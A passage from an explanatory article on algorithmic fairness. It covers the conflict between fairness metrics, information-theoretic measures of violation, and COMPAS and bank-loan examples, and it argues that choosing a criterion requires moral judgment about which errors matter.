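| Would repay | 24 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Repayers approved | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Defaulters approved | 2 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
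| Approved applicants who would repay | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Both metrics now hold because matching has made the base rates equal. The comparison shows that the model treats people with similar incomes alike. But if fewer members of group B have a steady income because employers discriminate against them, a comparison matched on income does not show that injustice. Someone still has to decide whether applicants are accountable for their incomes, as under the 2019 framework.

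Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, take a related approach to a different pair of metrics. They use the legal idea of business necessity, which can excuse a practice with unequal effects if the business needs it. Statistical parity is appropriate if necessity excuses none of the causal influences on the outcome, predictive parity if it excuses all of them, and intermediate criteria if it excuses some. Both metrics therefore fit within one theory, but choosing which criterion to apply requires judging which influences are excusable.

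### Degrees of fairness

A model that can't satisfy every metric may still be able to improve on several. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, measure violations using mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the variables are independent. Writing I for mutual information, the rules of information theory give

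I(Ŷ; Z) + I(Y; Z | Ŷ) = I(Y; Z) + I(Ŷ; Z | Y).

The terms on the left measure violations of statistical parity and predictive value parity, and those on the right measure the difference in base rates and the violation of equalized odds.

Our bank satisfies equalized odds, so the last term is zero. The difference in base rates is 0.067 bits, of which 0.024 appears as a violation of statistical parity and 0.043 as a violation of predictive value parity. Violating equalized odds would make the total on the left larger, so reducing that violation reduces the combined violation of the other two metrics, though not necessarily each of them. In experiments on three standard datasets, Hertweck and Räz found that training a model to do better on one metric sometimes improved another.

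This doesn't contradict the approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, because models can improve on several metrics at once and still be far from satisfying them all. A smaller total in bits also doesn't mean that a model is morally better, because the measure gives no special weight to denying someone a loan they deserve.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair, because two groups can satisfy every criterion and still differ in ways the checklist doesn't cover. Approximate fairness remains possible, but the more the base rates differ, the more fairness a model must give up to keep the same predictive power. An auditor therefore can't avoid moral judgment by adding metrics, and needs some reason to care about certain differences more than others.

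Fleisher argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that the main problems with these criteria come from treating them as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness. If they are only evidence, a model can meet one metric and fail another without contradiction, because the evidence is simply mixed. For COMPAS, the unequal error rates would be a reason to investigate how the disparity arose. Chouldechova took a step toward this by adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones before the adjustment, and still 1.72 times as high after it.

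### Changing the decision itself

Ben Green argues in *Escaping the "Impossibility of Fairness"* (2021) that the conflict seems inescapable only because researchers study isolated decisions. Green would also consider the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm that follows from it. Institutions could then try to reduce those inequalities or change what happens to people who receive an unfavorable prediction.

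Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing helps show why the consequences matter. Suppose a court adds a fixed amount of time to the sentence of everyone rated high risk. Among people who won't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants is that extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, an extra year would mean about 11 more weeks for Black defendants on average, while an extra ten days would mean about two more days. The gap in false positive rates would be the same in both cases, but the second policy would do far less harm.

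Changing the conditions before the decision can also reduce the mathematical conflict. In the earlier example of unfair loan terms, offering group B the same terms as group A would raise its base rate from 30% to 50%. With group A's PPV and true positive rate, group B's false positive rate would rise from 5.7% to 13.3%, closer to group A's 20%. The conflict would disappear only if the base rates were equal.

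The bank can change its own terms, but it can't quickly repair unequal schooling or wages. While those inequalities remain, it still has to decide which errors to reduce. Even with Green's approach, it needs a moral view about who has a claim to a loan.
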